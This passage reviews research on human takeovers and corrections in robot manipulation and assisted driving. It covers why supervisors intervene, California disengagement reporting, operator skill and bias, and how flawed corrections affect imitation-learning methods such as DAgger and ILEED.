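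Operators can see the robot's current movement but not which approach the policy is converging on. An operator who prefers the right side may therefore pull the gripper away from a workable approach on the left. The correction is competent, but a policy trained to copy it will have examples of both approaches from similar positions.

The evidence that the strategies differ is indirect. Q* penalises delay, so people who used the same strategy but worked more slowly would also get lower values with a similar success rate. Counting how often each side grasped from the left or the right would be a more direct test.

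The trained estimate of Q* may also underrate good approaches that the reference policy never used, which would make corrections look worse on both the suboptimality and the progress scores. In theory, Q* gives the correct value for any action, but a trained estimate is usually most accurate for the actions in its training data.

### The adaptation stage on humanoids and simpler arms

The eight participants used a SpaceMouse to move the gripper along three axes and a separate command to open or close it, giving them four degrees of freedom but no way to rotate the gripper. The researchers chose this setup to make timely, consistent corrections easier, and they also kept the arm's starting pose and the goal position fixed for each task. Operators might do worse with a more complicated robot or a more varied task. With only eight people, all familiar with remote operation, the study can't show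 how much correction quality varies among operators in general.

Taking over a humanoid is much harder. On XPENG's robot, which has a 50-dimensional action space, one person decides when to intervene and another makes the correction. A supervisor watches for failures and pauses the policy. An operator in motion-capture equipment sees the robot's situation through a headset and lines up their body and hands with the robot's as closely as possible. The supervisor then switches control to the operator, while software smooths sudden changes in the joint angles.

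Even after this preparation, *ROVE* describes an adaptation stage in which highly skilled operators move hesitantly or unsteadily. Some retract the hand, some carry on from a position close to failure, and some spend time getting used to the robot's pose. The stage ends when the operator starts making substantial progress on the task. *ROVE* attributes this stage to the number of joints and their limits, the lack of touch and force feedback, imperfect translation of human movements into robot movements, and differences in skill.

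This describes typical behaviour but does not measure how much worse the first seconds are. The training results give some indirect support. A policy that imitated all the corrections often hesitated too, and it succeeded less often on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

Part of the problem comes from the interface. When an operator takes direct control of a robotic hand, for example, it immediately copies the pose of the operator's hand. If the robot is holding a drill while the operator's hand is open and relaxed, the robot's fingers loosen and may drop it. An operator can avoid this by first matching the robot's pose, but *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) warns that the matching movement can end up in the correction data.

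*Hand-in-the-Loop* tested an interface that copies only the changes in the operator's finger positions after the takeover. This almost eliminated the jump in the hand's commands. Once the operator was in control, the interface also reduced retries from eight to one and the average time from 52.9 to 42.8 seconds over ten trials of picking up and placing small parts. The gap between the two operators' average times shrank from 18.0 to 5.6 seconds, which suggests that some of the apparent difference in skill came from the interface.

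These figures are rough because they come from only two operators and ten trials. Operators succeeded in pressing a drill's trigger in eight of ten trials with the new interface, compared with all ten without it. They sometimes needed a moment to get used to how it moved the fingers. *Hand-in-the-Loop* still lists "panic-induced noise" among the flaws of human corrections.

An arm with a simple gripper avoids much of this trouble. A SpaceMouse moves the arm in small steps from its current position, so the operator has no pose to match. Some two-armed robots use leader arms, which the operator holds. These mirror the robot's arms while the policy is in control, so the operator takes over from the right position. *ROVE* notes that such devices often allow smooth corrections. Yet nearly a third of the eight participants' correction segments went backwards, even though they used a SpaceMouse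 with a gripper. Even without a pose mismatch, the operator still has to work out what has gone wrong and how to fix it.

### Corrections compared with leaving the robot alone

Researchers can also judge an intervention without a reference policy, by comparing it with what the robot does when left alone in the same situation. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, with 27 people who supervised a tracked robot exploring four simulated tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded behaviour up to the moment they stepped in. They could intervene once per tunnel, by choosing a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and measured how much area the robot explored.

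The robot explored more when the 5 experienced and 11 intermediate participants intervened than it did alone. Interventions by the 11 novices made no significant difference on average, and some reduced the area covered. The novices also stepped in earlier. A prompt takeover is not always a good one, since a robot that looks stuck may free itself. One participant deliberately waited 10 to 20 seconds for this reason. An experienced participant thought the robot would have returned to the most efficient task without help if they had been more patient.

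In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. Participants could intervene only once per tunnel, and most had presumably done so by then, so the result may exaggerate the harm from human help.

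Human help had clearer benefits in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which covers 16 real search missions with teams of robots. Teams with a human operator found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety incidents than robots alone, although they were slower to respond to information from the robots. The operators spent much of their time directing the robots, so the results are better evidence about human guidance in general than about short corrections.

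For drones, the evidence mostly concerns delay. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), a pilot used a joystick to indicate the right steering while a drone flew itself, as DAgger requires. If the drone suddenly turned towards a tree, the pilot's reaction time made the label late, so the researchers let the pilot label a recording played at a third of normal speed. With a reaction time of half a second, the label would lag by about 0.17 seconds of flight instead of 0.5. A supervisor who takes over a moving machine has to react in real time.

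## Why people take over and what their silence means

Drivers often take over when the policy has done nothing wrong, and they do not correct many of its bad actions. Whether a driver takes over is therefore weak evidence of how well the policy was driving.

### The reasons drivers give

For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 people who used Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver assistance. Most also had the beta version of Full Self-Driving, which works on city streets. Some drivers took over because the car made a plain mistake, such as steering towards a neighbouring vehicle or running a red light.

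Drivers also took over when they expected the car to make a mistake. For example, they stepped in before a left turn across oncoming traffic because they didn't trust the car to judge the gap. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done.

Drivers also took over because they were in a hurry or enjoyed driving. One switched the system off near a woman on a corner with her dog because a clumsy turn in front of her would be embarrassing, though the driver thought the car probably wouldn't hit her. Others wanted to spare a nervous passenger or avoid angering the people behind them. These social takeovers are hard to classify, because a car that confuses people at a junction is arguably driving badly even if it is safe.

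The interviews don't show how common each reason is. People probably remember frightening or embarrassing moments better than routine takeovers, such as those to leave a motorway.

*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* comes closer to a count of drivers' reasons, because its participants recorded a voice note after each intervention. For a week, 17 Porsche employees commuted in a car that controlled its speed but left the steering to them. They intervened 3,335 times in 92.8 hours, about once every 1.3 kilometres. In each note they described the situation, what they had done and why, and what they had wanted the car to do.

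Personal preference was the most common type of reason. In one example, the car slowed for a bend as designed, but the driver pressed the accelerator to go through it faster. The other two types were situations outside the system's intended use, such as red traffic lights, and errors in the map or sensor data. The participants already knew the system, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result. But the system couldn't respond to traffic lights or give way, and the count included changes to the set speed, so neither the rate nor the mix of reasons should carry over directly to a self-driving car in a city.

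### Takeovers in production cars

Most takeovers come without a stated reason, so researchers try to infer one from the car's motion and the road. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) covers 214 takeovers from Super Cruise, Cadillac's highway driver assistance, and 525 from Autopilot. The researchers grouped the takeovers by the car's speed, acceleration and steering in the ten seconds after the assistance switched off. Their clustering algorithm started with each takeover as its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. They then chose how many groups to keep by looking at the tree of merges.

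| Type of takeover | Super Cruise | Autopilot | Mean speed at switch-off (Super Cruise / Autopilot) | Left the highway within a minute (Super Cruise / Autopilot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (little change in speed or steering) | 143 | 324 | 101 / 102 km/h | 41% / 40% |
| Braking | 52 | 119 | 93 / 83 km/h | 42% / 50% |
| Accelerating | 12 | 42 | 39 / 42 km/h | 33% / 43% |
| Evasive manoeuvre | 7 | 25 | 20 / 29 km/h | 14% / 44% |
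| Swerve to the right | none | 14 | none / 22 km/h | none / 21% |

About 63% of the takeovers were normal, and only 4% were evasive manoeuvres. Even the evasive manoeuvres happened in slow, dense traffic, so few resembled high-speed emergencies.

Many drivers who took over by braking seem to have been preparing for something they could see ahead, so searching for braking may not be a reliable way to find policy failures. When an exit followed a braking takeover, it came about 15 seconds later on average, compared with 22 to 30 seconds after a normal takeover. When no exit followed, the car's speed fell to around 30 km/h on average at some point in the next minute, often because of traffic.

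The exit figures don't prove that 40% of drivers took over in order to leave the highway. Yang and colleagues don't compare them with how often cars pass exits in ordinary driving, and a driver can correct a real mistake by the system just before an exit. A normal takeover can also follow a mistake, because a driver who catches a drift early needs to move the wheel only slightly. The study also tested each system with only eight drivers, all men.

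Wang and Zhou removed planned manoeuvres from their 16,446 takeovers before they analysed how people drove. Automatic rules flagged turns, lane changes and stops at lights or signs, and reviewers then checked the video and signals. This left 6,206 takeovers (38%). The takeovers they removed also included cases with an unclear context, so planned manoeuvres made up at most 62% of the total.

A developer might not want to discard all of these takeovers. Many driver-assistance systems can't stop for red lights, so a takeover at one isn't a sign of a malfunction. But if the next version is supposed to handle traffic lights, the driver's braking is a useful demonstration. Whether a takeover marks a failure therefore depends on what the developer expects the policy to do.

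Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical cases. In 43% of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 11%, another vehicle had suddenly cut in. In 13%, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or didn't match them. This suggests a perception fault, but the recordings can't show whether a sensor, the tracking software or something else was responsible.

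MIT researchers looked for danger in a larger set of 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations", according to the abstract of *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), so at most 46% of the disengagements involved one. Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary posted on the technology site Slashdot, reports that drivers acted in anticipation in 90.6% of the tricky situations and reacted quickly in only 4.5%. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* notes that the data contained no crashes, which limits what researchers can learn from them about drivers who fail to respond.

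Anticipation is good for safety but makes the log harder to interpret. If the driver takes over before the policy has done anything wrong, a training method that marks the seconds before the takeover as bad would penalise ordinary driving.

Still, takeovers carry information about the policy. Wang and Zhou studied moments when a car was closing on the vehicle ahead. They estimated how fast the gap would have been shrinking, relative to its size, if a typical driver had controlled the car for the previous second. For each 0.01 per second by which the car's actual rate exceeded this estimate, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter-second were about 20% higher. At a gap of 50 metres, 0.01 per second means closing half a metre per second faster. But adding this measure only slightly improved a model that already included the current closing speed, so much of the timing still depended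 on something else.

### Disengagement reports to regulators

Until 2026, companies that tested autonomous vehicles in California had to report their disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. These reports were the best-known public count of takeovers. The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered disengagements only when the technology detected a failure or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately.

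The second case leaves a lot to the company's judgement. If a cyclist wobbles and the test driver brakes, the company has to decide whether safety required it. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles and their drivers take over 50 times. One company reports all 50, or one disengagement every 2,000 miles. The other decides afterwards that only five were necessary and reports one every 20,000 miles, which makes it look ten times better even though its drivers took over just as often.

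Published figures for the share of disengagements that test drivers initiate vary widely. In Google's first report, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, the software detected 272 failures over 14 months, and test drivers chose to take over for safety 69 times, or 20% of the total. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a study in which test drivers initiated 80% of disengagements, because they felt uncomfortable or didn't trust the car enough. The difference could reflect the vehicles, the drivers or what each company chose to count.

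Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because teams report different things. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) analysed more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 and found the written descriptions often ambiguous, because companies gave different amounts of detail. The study therefore also used public videos of autonomous vehicles to judge what would have happened if nobody had taken over.

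California dropped the requirement in new regulations on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the old reports included "precautionary or routine interventions" and didn't provide meaningful safety insights. It describes the former rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, which is broader than the rule's own definition. If even the regulator described the rule differently from how it was written, companies could easily have differed on what counted.

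*Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a California State Assembly hearing, lists what companies must now report instead. They must report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. They must also report total miles and any driverless vehicle that gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive it away. During testing, they must report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking counts if the car slows by 3 m/s or more and decelerates at over 5 m/s² for at least half a second.

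The braking threshold is much easier to compare across companies than test drivers' reasons for taking over. But the new reports cover few discretionary takeovers, so outsiders will know less about how often test drivers step in when nothing has broken. It is also unclear whether a misjudgement, such as pulling into too small a gap, would count as a system failure.

### What developers say they do with takeovers

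In Porsche's commuter study, the researchers, most of whom work for the company, suggest that takeovers could serve as feedback for improving driver assistance and adapting it to individual drivers. Wayve, by contrast, reported in 2019 that it had trained a car directly on a safety driver's interventions.

Discretionary takeovers are useful for adapting a car to its owner. If one driver always accelerates through bends and another always slows down, the car can learn a different speed for each. A single policy trained on both drivers' corrections would receive contradictory examples, and neither driver's corrections would reveal a fault in the policy. DRARL, a training method for driving policies, tries to filter out discretionary takeovers automatically.

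Tesla now asks drivers why they took over, which should help separate preferences from mistakes. The answers are still rough labels, since a driver in a hurry may pick whichever option is quickest. The list of options also doesn't show which takeovers Tesla trains on or how much weight it gives each reason.

### When nobody takes over

In *Take the Wheel* (2016), Mok, Johns and colleagues tested how readily people correct mildly bad driving. Forty adults sat in a driving simulator at Stanford University while the car drove itself for about 12 minutes. For half, the car stayed in the middle of its lane, and for the other half, it weaved within its lane four times, for ten seconds each time.

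All participants could press a button to switch the automation off and drive manually. Half could also grab the steering wheel to take control briefly, and the automation resumed when they let go. Among the people whose car weaved, nine of the ten who could grab the wheel intervened at least once, compared with five of the ten who had only the button. Some of those who did nothing said that the driving wasn't bad enough to justify switching the automation off.

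The researchers didn't analyse interventions during perfect driving because it gave people no reason to intervene, so the experiment can't show how often people correct a car that is driving well. People did seem less alert in the perfectly driven car. Ten of the 20 showed signs of sleepiness, and eight of them closed their eyes for more than a second at a time. In the weaving car, five of 20 yawned and nobody closed their eyes for that long. Better driving may therefore make the absence of a takeover less informative, because the supervisor is less likely to be watching.

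A second experiment tested 20 high school students and 20 people aged 60 to 77, all with the weaving car. Thirteen students intervened, but only six of the older participants did. All the older participants said they had noticed the bad driving, but many still trusted the car and thought it drove better than they did in the simulator. The option to grab the wheel made little difference in either group (seven students against six, and three older participants in each condition). The larger effect in the first experiment could therefore be partly due to chance.

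Across both experiments, 27 of the 60 people whose car weaved never corrected it. The instructions probably contributed, since Mok and colleagues told participants they were helping to train the car and should let it do most of the driving. Car owners don't get such instructions, but they may be just as reluctant to interrupt a system they bought to do the driving.

There are at least three reasons why a supervisor might leave a bad action alone:

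- They don't notice it. Some of the high school students said they hadn't been aware of any bad driving. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, based on 290 non-critical disengagements, found that drivers looked away from the road for longer when Autopilot was active.
- They wait for the car to recover. In the Stanford simulator, this would have worked every time, because the weaving stopped after ten seconds.
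- They notice it and decide to tolerate it, as the older participants did.

Suppose a policy makes 100 mistakes and the driver notices 80 of them. The car corrects 20 of those before the driver decides what to do, and the driver tolerates another 30. The log then contains 30 takeovers, and a developer might label the stretches containing the other 70 mistakes as good driving.

Most of those 70 mistakes are probably mild, brief or easy to miss, such as a slight wobble or a late but harmless brake, because an attentive driver is likely to take over when the car swerves dangerously. A policy that learns from these mistakes as examples of good driving could keep the habits indefinitely, because nobody finds any single instance worth correcting.

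Drivers who leave the car alone often do approve of its driving. Of the 17 Porsche commuters, 13 agreed that they were satisfied with the system outside the situations where they had intervened, three were neutral and one disagreed. They could adjust the car with a pedal or lever, and the researchers had encouraged them to intervene whenever they wanted. This makes the absence of a takeover better evidence of approval than it would be if drivers had to switch everything off to correct the car. But a general answer at the end of a week can't show that any particular stretch of driving was good.

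Drivers also choose when and where to use the automation. Some of the Tesla users whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed kept Full Self-Driving off on unfamiliar roads or when they were tired, and others stopped using it for a while after a bad software update. Stretches without takeovers therefore come disproportionately from places and conditions in which drivers already trusted the car. If everyone switches the system off when it starts to rain, weeks of driving without a takeover can include almost no data on wet roads.

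## Differences between supervisors and changes over time

Two people supervising the same policy will take over at different moments and correct it differently, and neither will be fully consistent from day to day. Collecting more corrections averages out much of this variation, but it does not remove an error that all supervisors make in the same direction.

A simple model separates the sources of error. Let a* be the best action in a recurring situation, such as how hard to brake for a queue ahead. The action in person i's j-th correction is

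a_ij = a* + b + u_i + e_ij.

The shared bias, b, is the average error across all supervisors. The term u_i is the difference between person i's usual action and the average supervisor's, and its variance, σ_u², is the between-person variance. The last term, e_ij, changes from one correction to the next, and its variance, σ_w², is the within-person variance. If m people each make n corrections with independent errors, the mean action is centred on a* + b, with variance

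σ_u² / m + σ_w² / (m·n).

Suppose the best deceleration is 2 m/s² and supervisors average 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between supervisors and 0.9 between corrections by the same supervisor. The mean of 100 corrections by one person will typically be about 0.6 away from 2.5, because averaging one person's corrections doesn't remove that person's habits. If 25 people each make four corrections, the typical gap falls to 0.15. Both means are still centred on 2.5, so collecting more data this way won't remove the 0.5 m/s² error.

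The model assumes a single best action. If half the supervisors steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the mean of their actions leads straight into it.

How consistent an operator appears also depends on what the policy can observe. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) points out that operators respond to cues on their own display. If the policy doesn't receive those cues, even a consistent operator can look erratic in the training data.

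### How much people differ

In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues tested 32 drivers in a simulator. The automation signaled the driver to take over, and the car ahead braked as hard as it could, either at the same moment or one second later. The driver got full control in some drives, while in others the car gave equal weight to the driver's input and the recorded input of an experienced driver.

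When the request and the braking came at the same time, drivers took between 0 and 3.3 seconds to brake. This range includes both differences between drivers and each driver's own variation, so it can't be used to estimate either.

Shared control kept drivers further from a collision on average. It also reduced the differences between drivers when they had the extra second, but widened them in the more urgent case, in which several drivers crashed. With shared control, 26 drivers did better than without it, five did about equally well, and only one did clearly worse. Zhou and colleagues report statistically significant differences in reaction time and workload between that one driver and the five, but one driver is too few for such a test. Shared control also complicates training, because the car's motion reflects both the driver's input and the automation's. A developer would need to log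 the driver's own pedal and steering inputs to know what the correction was.

Robot operators differ in how much they intervene. Ai, Luey and colleagues (*I3L*, 2026) had three people with different amounts of experience correct a robot arm that was learning to hang up mugs. In the first of three rounds, the operators were in control for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. Over all three rounds, the shares were 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%.

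Assuming the last two rounds were equally long, the three operators averaged about 10%, 13% and 14% across them. The operator who started at twice the others' level was in the middle, at about 13%. But each operator had a separate training history, so these figures reflect differences between the policies as well as the people.

### Operator skill and the trained policy

The best-known comparison of operator skill uses complete demonstrations. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced the Robomimic tasks in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. For four of the simulated tasks, they collected 50 demonstrations from each of six people. They sorted these operators into three pairs by experience and trained policies on different combinations of the operators' data. One type of policy used only the current observation, and the other also had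 a memory of recent ones.

| Operators who supplied the data | Moving a can, no memory | Moving a can, with memory | Placing a nut on a rod, no memory | Placing a nut on a rod, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two worse | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Two adequate | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Two better | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Two worse and two better | 76.0% | 100.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
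| All six | 86.0% | 100.0% | 52.7% | 78.0% |

The percentages are the trained policies' success rates. Operator skill mattered most on the task that needed precision. On that task, the policy without memory succeeded more than twice as often when trained on the better pair's data as when trained on the worse pair's. Adding the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's made that policy less successful but made the policy with memory more successful. Whether a developer should discard a weak operator's data therefore depends partly on the learning method.

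With only two people at each level, these results can't separate skill from personal strategy. They also don't show how well the same people would have corrected a robot that was already in trouble.

Even among successful demonstrations, quality affects the trained policy. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) compared demonstrations of a gear-assembly task that people recorded with and without a software assistant. With equal numbers of successful demonstrations, the policy trained on assisted data grasped the gear in 19 of 20 trials and inserted it in 9. The policy trained on unassisted data grasped the gear in 6 trials and inserted it in none.

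Researchers have also tried to score demonstrations automatically. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) gives higher scores to demonstrations that are varied but whose actions can be predicted well from the state, and checks its scores against quality labels from human experts. Those labels are an imperfect guide to which demonstrations help a policy. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how each demonstration affected the trained policy's success. They used influence functions, which approximate how a result would change if one training example counted for slightly more.

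On the Robomimic tasks, the mutual-information method kept the demonstrations with the highest human ratings, but the policies trained on CUPID's selections did at least as well. On the nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also uses influence functions and reports that they filter out low-quality demonstrations, such as failures.

### Changes in the same person

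A supervisor's standards can shift with the policy's recent behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells, by rating each step from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds the dog behaved badly, adequately or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third, the dog took the same adequate but indirect route for every group.

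People who had seen bad behaviour gave the first step of that route an average rating of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen adequate behaviour and −10.8 from those who had seen good behaviour. Fatigue can't explain the difference, because all the groups were at the same point in the session.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles an advantage because it depends on how the policy usually behaves. The match isn't exact, since people gave clearly negative ratings when a dog repeated its usual adequate step, which has an advantage of zero. The raters had seen examples of good behaviour before they started, so they may have been comparing the dog's behaviour with the target behaviour as well as with what it had done before.

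These were ratings rather than takeovers. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the same distinction may apply to other signals people give relative to current behaviour, but doesn't treat this as established. If it applies to takeovers, data pooled from several rounds of training will include some states in which the supervisor accepted an action early on and corrected the same action later.

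In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined ratings that 50 people gave while watching agents learn three computer games. The same person often rated similar behaviour very differently, which could be random noise as well as drift in the person's standard. They then turned the ratings into comparisons between moments within the same five seconds, when a person's standard has little time to change. Removing this time limit made the trained agents perform worse, which is more informative about drift than the differences in ratings.

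They also trained a separate model of each person's ratings and combined the 50 models' outputs by voting. This worked well even when the group included less reliable raters. Voting reduces the effect of individual quirks, but if everyone prefers the same wrong behaviour, the vote will favour it.

Supervisors may take over later as a policy improves, because seeing fewer mistakes gives them more reason to trust it and wait. There is little direct evidence for this. Liang and colleagues suggest that trust may affect how much spare time drivers need in a takeover, but call the relationship underexplored. Some of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track had expected the car to handle the obstacle. But in the block-placing experiment with 60 people, participants corrected the competent robot earlier than the weak one. Both effects could be real, because a supervisor may hold a better policy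 to a higher standard while paying less attention to it.

A falling number of takeovers is therefore ambiguous unless the developer also tests the policy without human help. Ai and colleagues ran such tests on eight tasks. Over four rounds, takeovers per attempt fell by 63.4% and the time under human control fell by 72.0%. The final policies succeeded in at least 90% of unaided attempts on every task, so complacent supervisors can't explain most of the decline. The average takeover also became about a quarter shorter, perhaps because the supervisors had practised or the remaining mistakes were easier to correct. In the two simulated tasks, software performed the corrections once a person had decided to intervene, which could also explain the shorter takeovers.

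Long periods of passive monitoring can cause fatigue, which Liang and colleagues distinguish from drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep. A camera that only detects closing eyes may therefore miss a fatigued supervisor. Supervisors become less vigilant over a drive but respond faster with practice. These effects can offset each other, so the average response time can stay the same over a shift even as the quality of the corrections changes.

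Drift also makes a long session less informative than its length suggests. If the errors of any two corrections in a session have correlation r, the variance of the mean of n corrections is

σ_w² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The mean of 50 corrections with a correlation of r = 0.2 between them is about as reliable as the mean of five independent ones. If all supervisors tire in the same way, their late corrections share a bias that adding more supervisors won't remove.

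### Biases that supervisors share

People may correct a car towards a driving style they wouldn't want as passengers. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove in a simulator and later rode through some of the same situations in automated cars. The cars used four styles: the participant's own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. Participants didn't know one of the styles was their own.

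Drivers tended to prefer a more defensive driving style than their own. They also tended to prefer whichever style they believed was theirs, but this belief had little to do with how they had actually driven.

A supervisor is effectively a passenger until the takeover and a driver afterwards. The decision to take over may therefore reflect a preference for cautious driving, while the correction may reflect the person's own more aggressive habits. If so, imitating corrections would teach the vehicle to drive in a way that the same supervisors would later interrupt. Basu and colleagues didn't study takeovers, so this is only a possibility.

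Later work mostly supports the preference for caution. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, found that most people preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic, and only some preferred a style like their own. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) describes a survey of 352 people, most of whom wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. But people who trusted the technology wanted a car that drove like them, according to Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*. The survey relied on people's descriptions of their own driving, which the simulator participants had been poor at judging.

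Supervisors probably also share a bias toward braking too much. If most of them brake to give themselves more time, as distracted drivers seem to, their corrections will be consistent with each other but still too cautious. The driving experiments can't show how large this bias is.

A strategy can also be fragile even when people agree on it. In one of Agia and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. People slid the bin into place in two-thirds of the demonstrations, and in the rest they first picked it up and repositioned it. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable. The policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and always failed.

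Selecting for consistency didn't help, because the sliding demonstrations were the more uniform ones. CUPID selected data using the results of 25 trial runs, and its policies succeeded in 84–88% of attempts. Sliding was a reasonable choice when people recorded the demonstrations, so it wasn't a human error. However, a measure of consistency would also miss a shared bias.

### Estimating skill from the data

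A developer often knows who made each correction but not how skilled that person is. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proposed a method, ILEED, that estimates skill while it trains the policy. It represents the skills that state s requires as a list of numbers, f(s), and person i's ability in each skill as another list, ω_i. The person's expertise in that state is

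ρ_i(s) = sigmoid(f(s) · ω_i),

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

With K possible actions, the model assumes that person i chooses action a with probability

p_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / K,

where π* is the best policy. An expertise of 1 means acting like π*, and 0 means choosing at random. If there are four actions and π* brakes with probability 0.9, a person with expertise 0.8 brakes with probability 0.77, and a person with expertise 0.2 does so with probability 0.38. For continuous actions such as steering, lower expertise means a wider spread around the same central action.

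Nobody knows π* in advance, so ILEED replaces it with the policy it is learning. It adjusts the policy, f and every ω_i together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means minimising

L = −average of log p_i(a | s).

If a person's actions are often improbable under the current policy, the model lowers its estimate of their expertise, so their data have less influence on the policy.

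On the Robomimic nut task, ILEED averaged 66.4% success over seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for the policy with memory that ignored who had supplied the data. The gains were largest, at 7 to 8 points, when the data came from a single pair of similarly skilled people. They fell to 3 to 4 points for two pairs and zero for all six operators. If ILEED helped mainly by telling good operators from bad ones, the gains would probably be larger in groups with more varied skill. However, the larger datasets may have left less room for improvement, and each figure averages only three training runs.

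There is better evidence that the method can rank people. When Beliaev and colleagues divided chess players into five groups by rating, the estimated expertise rose with each higher-rated group, though only from 0.921 for the lowest to 0.933 for the highest.

ILEED treats poor skill as random variation around the best action, so it can't detect a bias that everyone shares. It may also underestimate the expertise of a skilled person who uses an unusual strategy.

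None of ILEED's experiments used takeover corrections, which break two of its assumptions. ILEED assumes that each person follows a fixed policy, but supervisors tire, learn and need time to adjust after taking control. Its theoretical analysis also assumes that everyone could visit every state, but supervisors choose when to step in, so a person who handles only the hardest situations could look less skilled than one who takes over early. Adding the time since the takeover to the state would let a person's estimated expertise rise during a correction, if each person had supplied enough corrections to fit the change.

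## How flawed corrections change the learned policy

Collecting more corrections doesn't fill the gap left by takeovers that always come late, just as it doesn't remove a bias that supervisors share.

### The DAgger guarantee with an imperfect supervisor

Ross and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a policy trained with DAgger can do. Leaving out a small constant, it is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u·T·ε.

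J is the expected total cost of a run of T time steps, such as the number of steps a car spends too close to the vehicle ahead. The star marks the expert who supplies the labels, even if that expert is flawed. The policy π disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states it visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. For behavioural cloning, the limit is J(π*) + T²ε, where ε is measured over the states that the expert visits.

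Suppose a run has 200 steps, ε is 0.001, u is 5 and the expert follows too closely for 6 steps per run. The DAgger limit is 6 + 5 × 200 × 0.001 = 7 steps, and the limit for cloning is 6 + 200² × 0.001 = 46. More data can shrink ε and bring both limits closer to 6, but not below it, because the formula compares the policy with the expert and not with ideal driving. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) states that the expert in such results can be any policy, including a suboptimal one.

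A policy can still be better than its supervisor, although the formula doesn't guarantee it. If a driver's steering errors are random, a policy that learns the driver's average action will steer more steadily than the driver does.

A weak supervisor also makes u larger. According to Ross and colleagues, u stays small if the expert can recover to a normal situation within a few steps. In the worst case, u grows with the length of the run, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than behavioral cloning's. For example, an operator who tends to drop the object after taking over turns the robot's small mistakes into serious ones.

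HG-DAgger doesn't meet the proof's requirement of an expert label in every state the policy visits. Its policy can match every label in the log and still make mistakes in the pre-takeover window.

### When corrections add anything to demonstrations

Flawed corrections are worth using only if demonstrations alone would produce a worse policy. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that this depends on whether the policy can represent the expert's behaviour and whether the expert ever visits the states the policy reaches.

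If the policy can represent the expert exactly, it can learn from demonstrations alone, given enough of them. On nearly all of seven standard simulated control tasks, behavioural cloning from 25 demonstrations performed within the expert's margin of error. If the policy can't represent the expert, and the expert never visits some of the states the policy reaches, the developer needs repeated access to the expert. In a middle case, the expert visits every state at least occasionally, and a developer with a simulator can give more weight to demonstrations from the states the policy visits most. The researchers suspect that this middle case is common in practice.

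A driving policy can learn to prolong its own mistakes if it receives its previous action as an input. Human drivers who are braking at one moment are usually still braking the next, so the policy learns to repeat its previous action. After one mistaken touch of the brake, the car keeps braking. Corrections that consist mostly of sustained braking would presumably strengthen this tendency.

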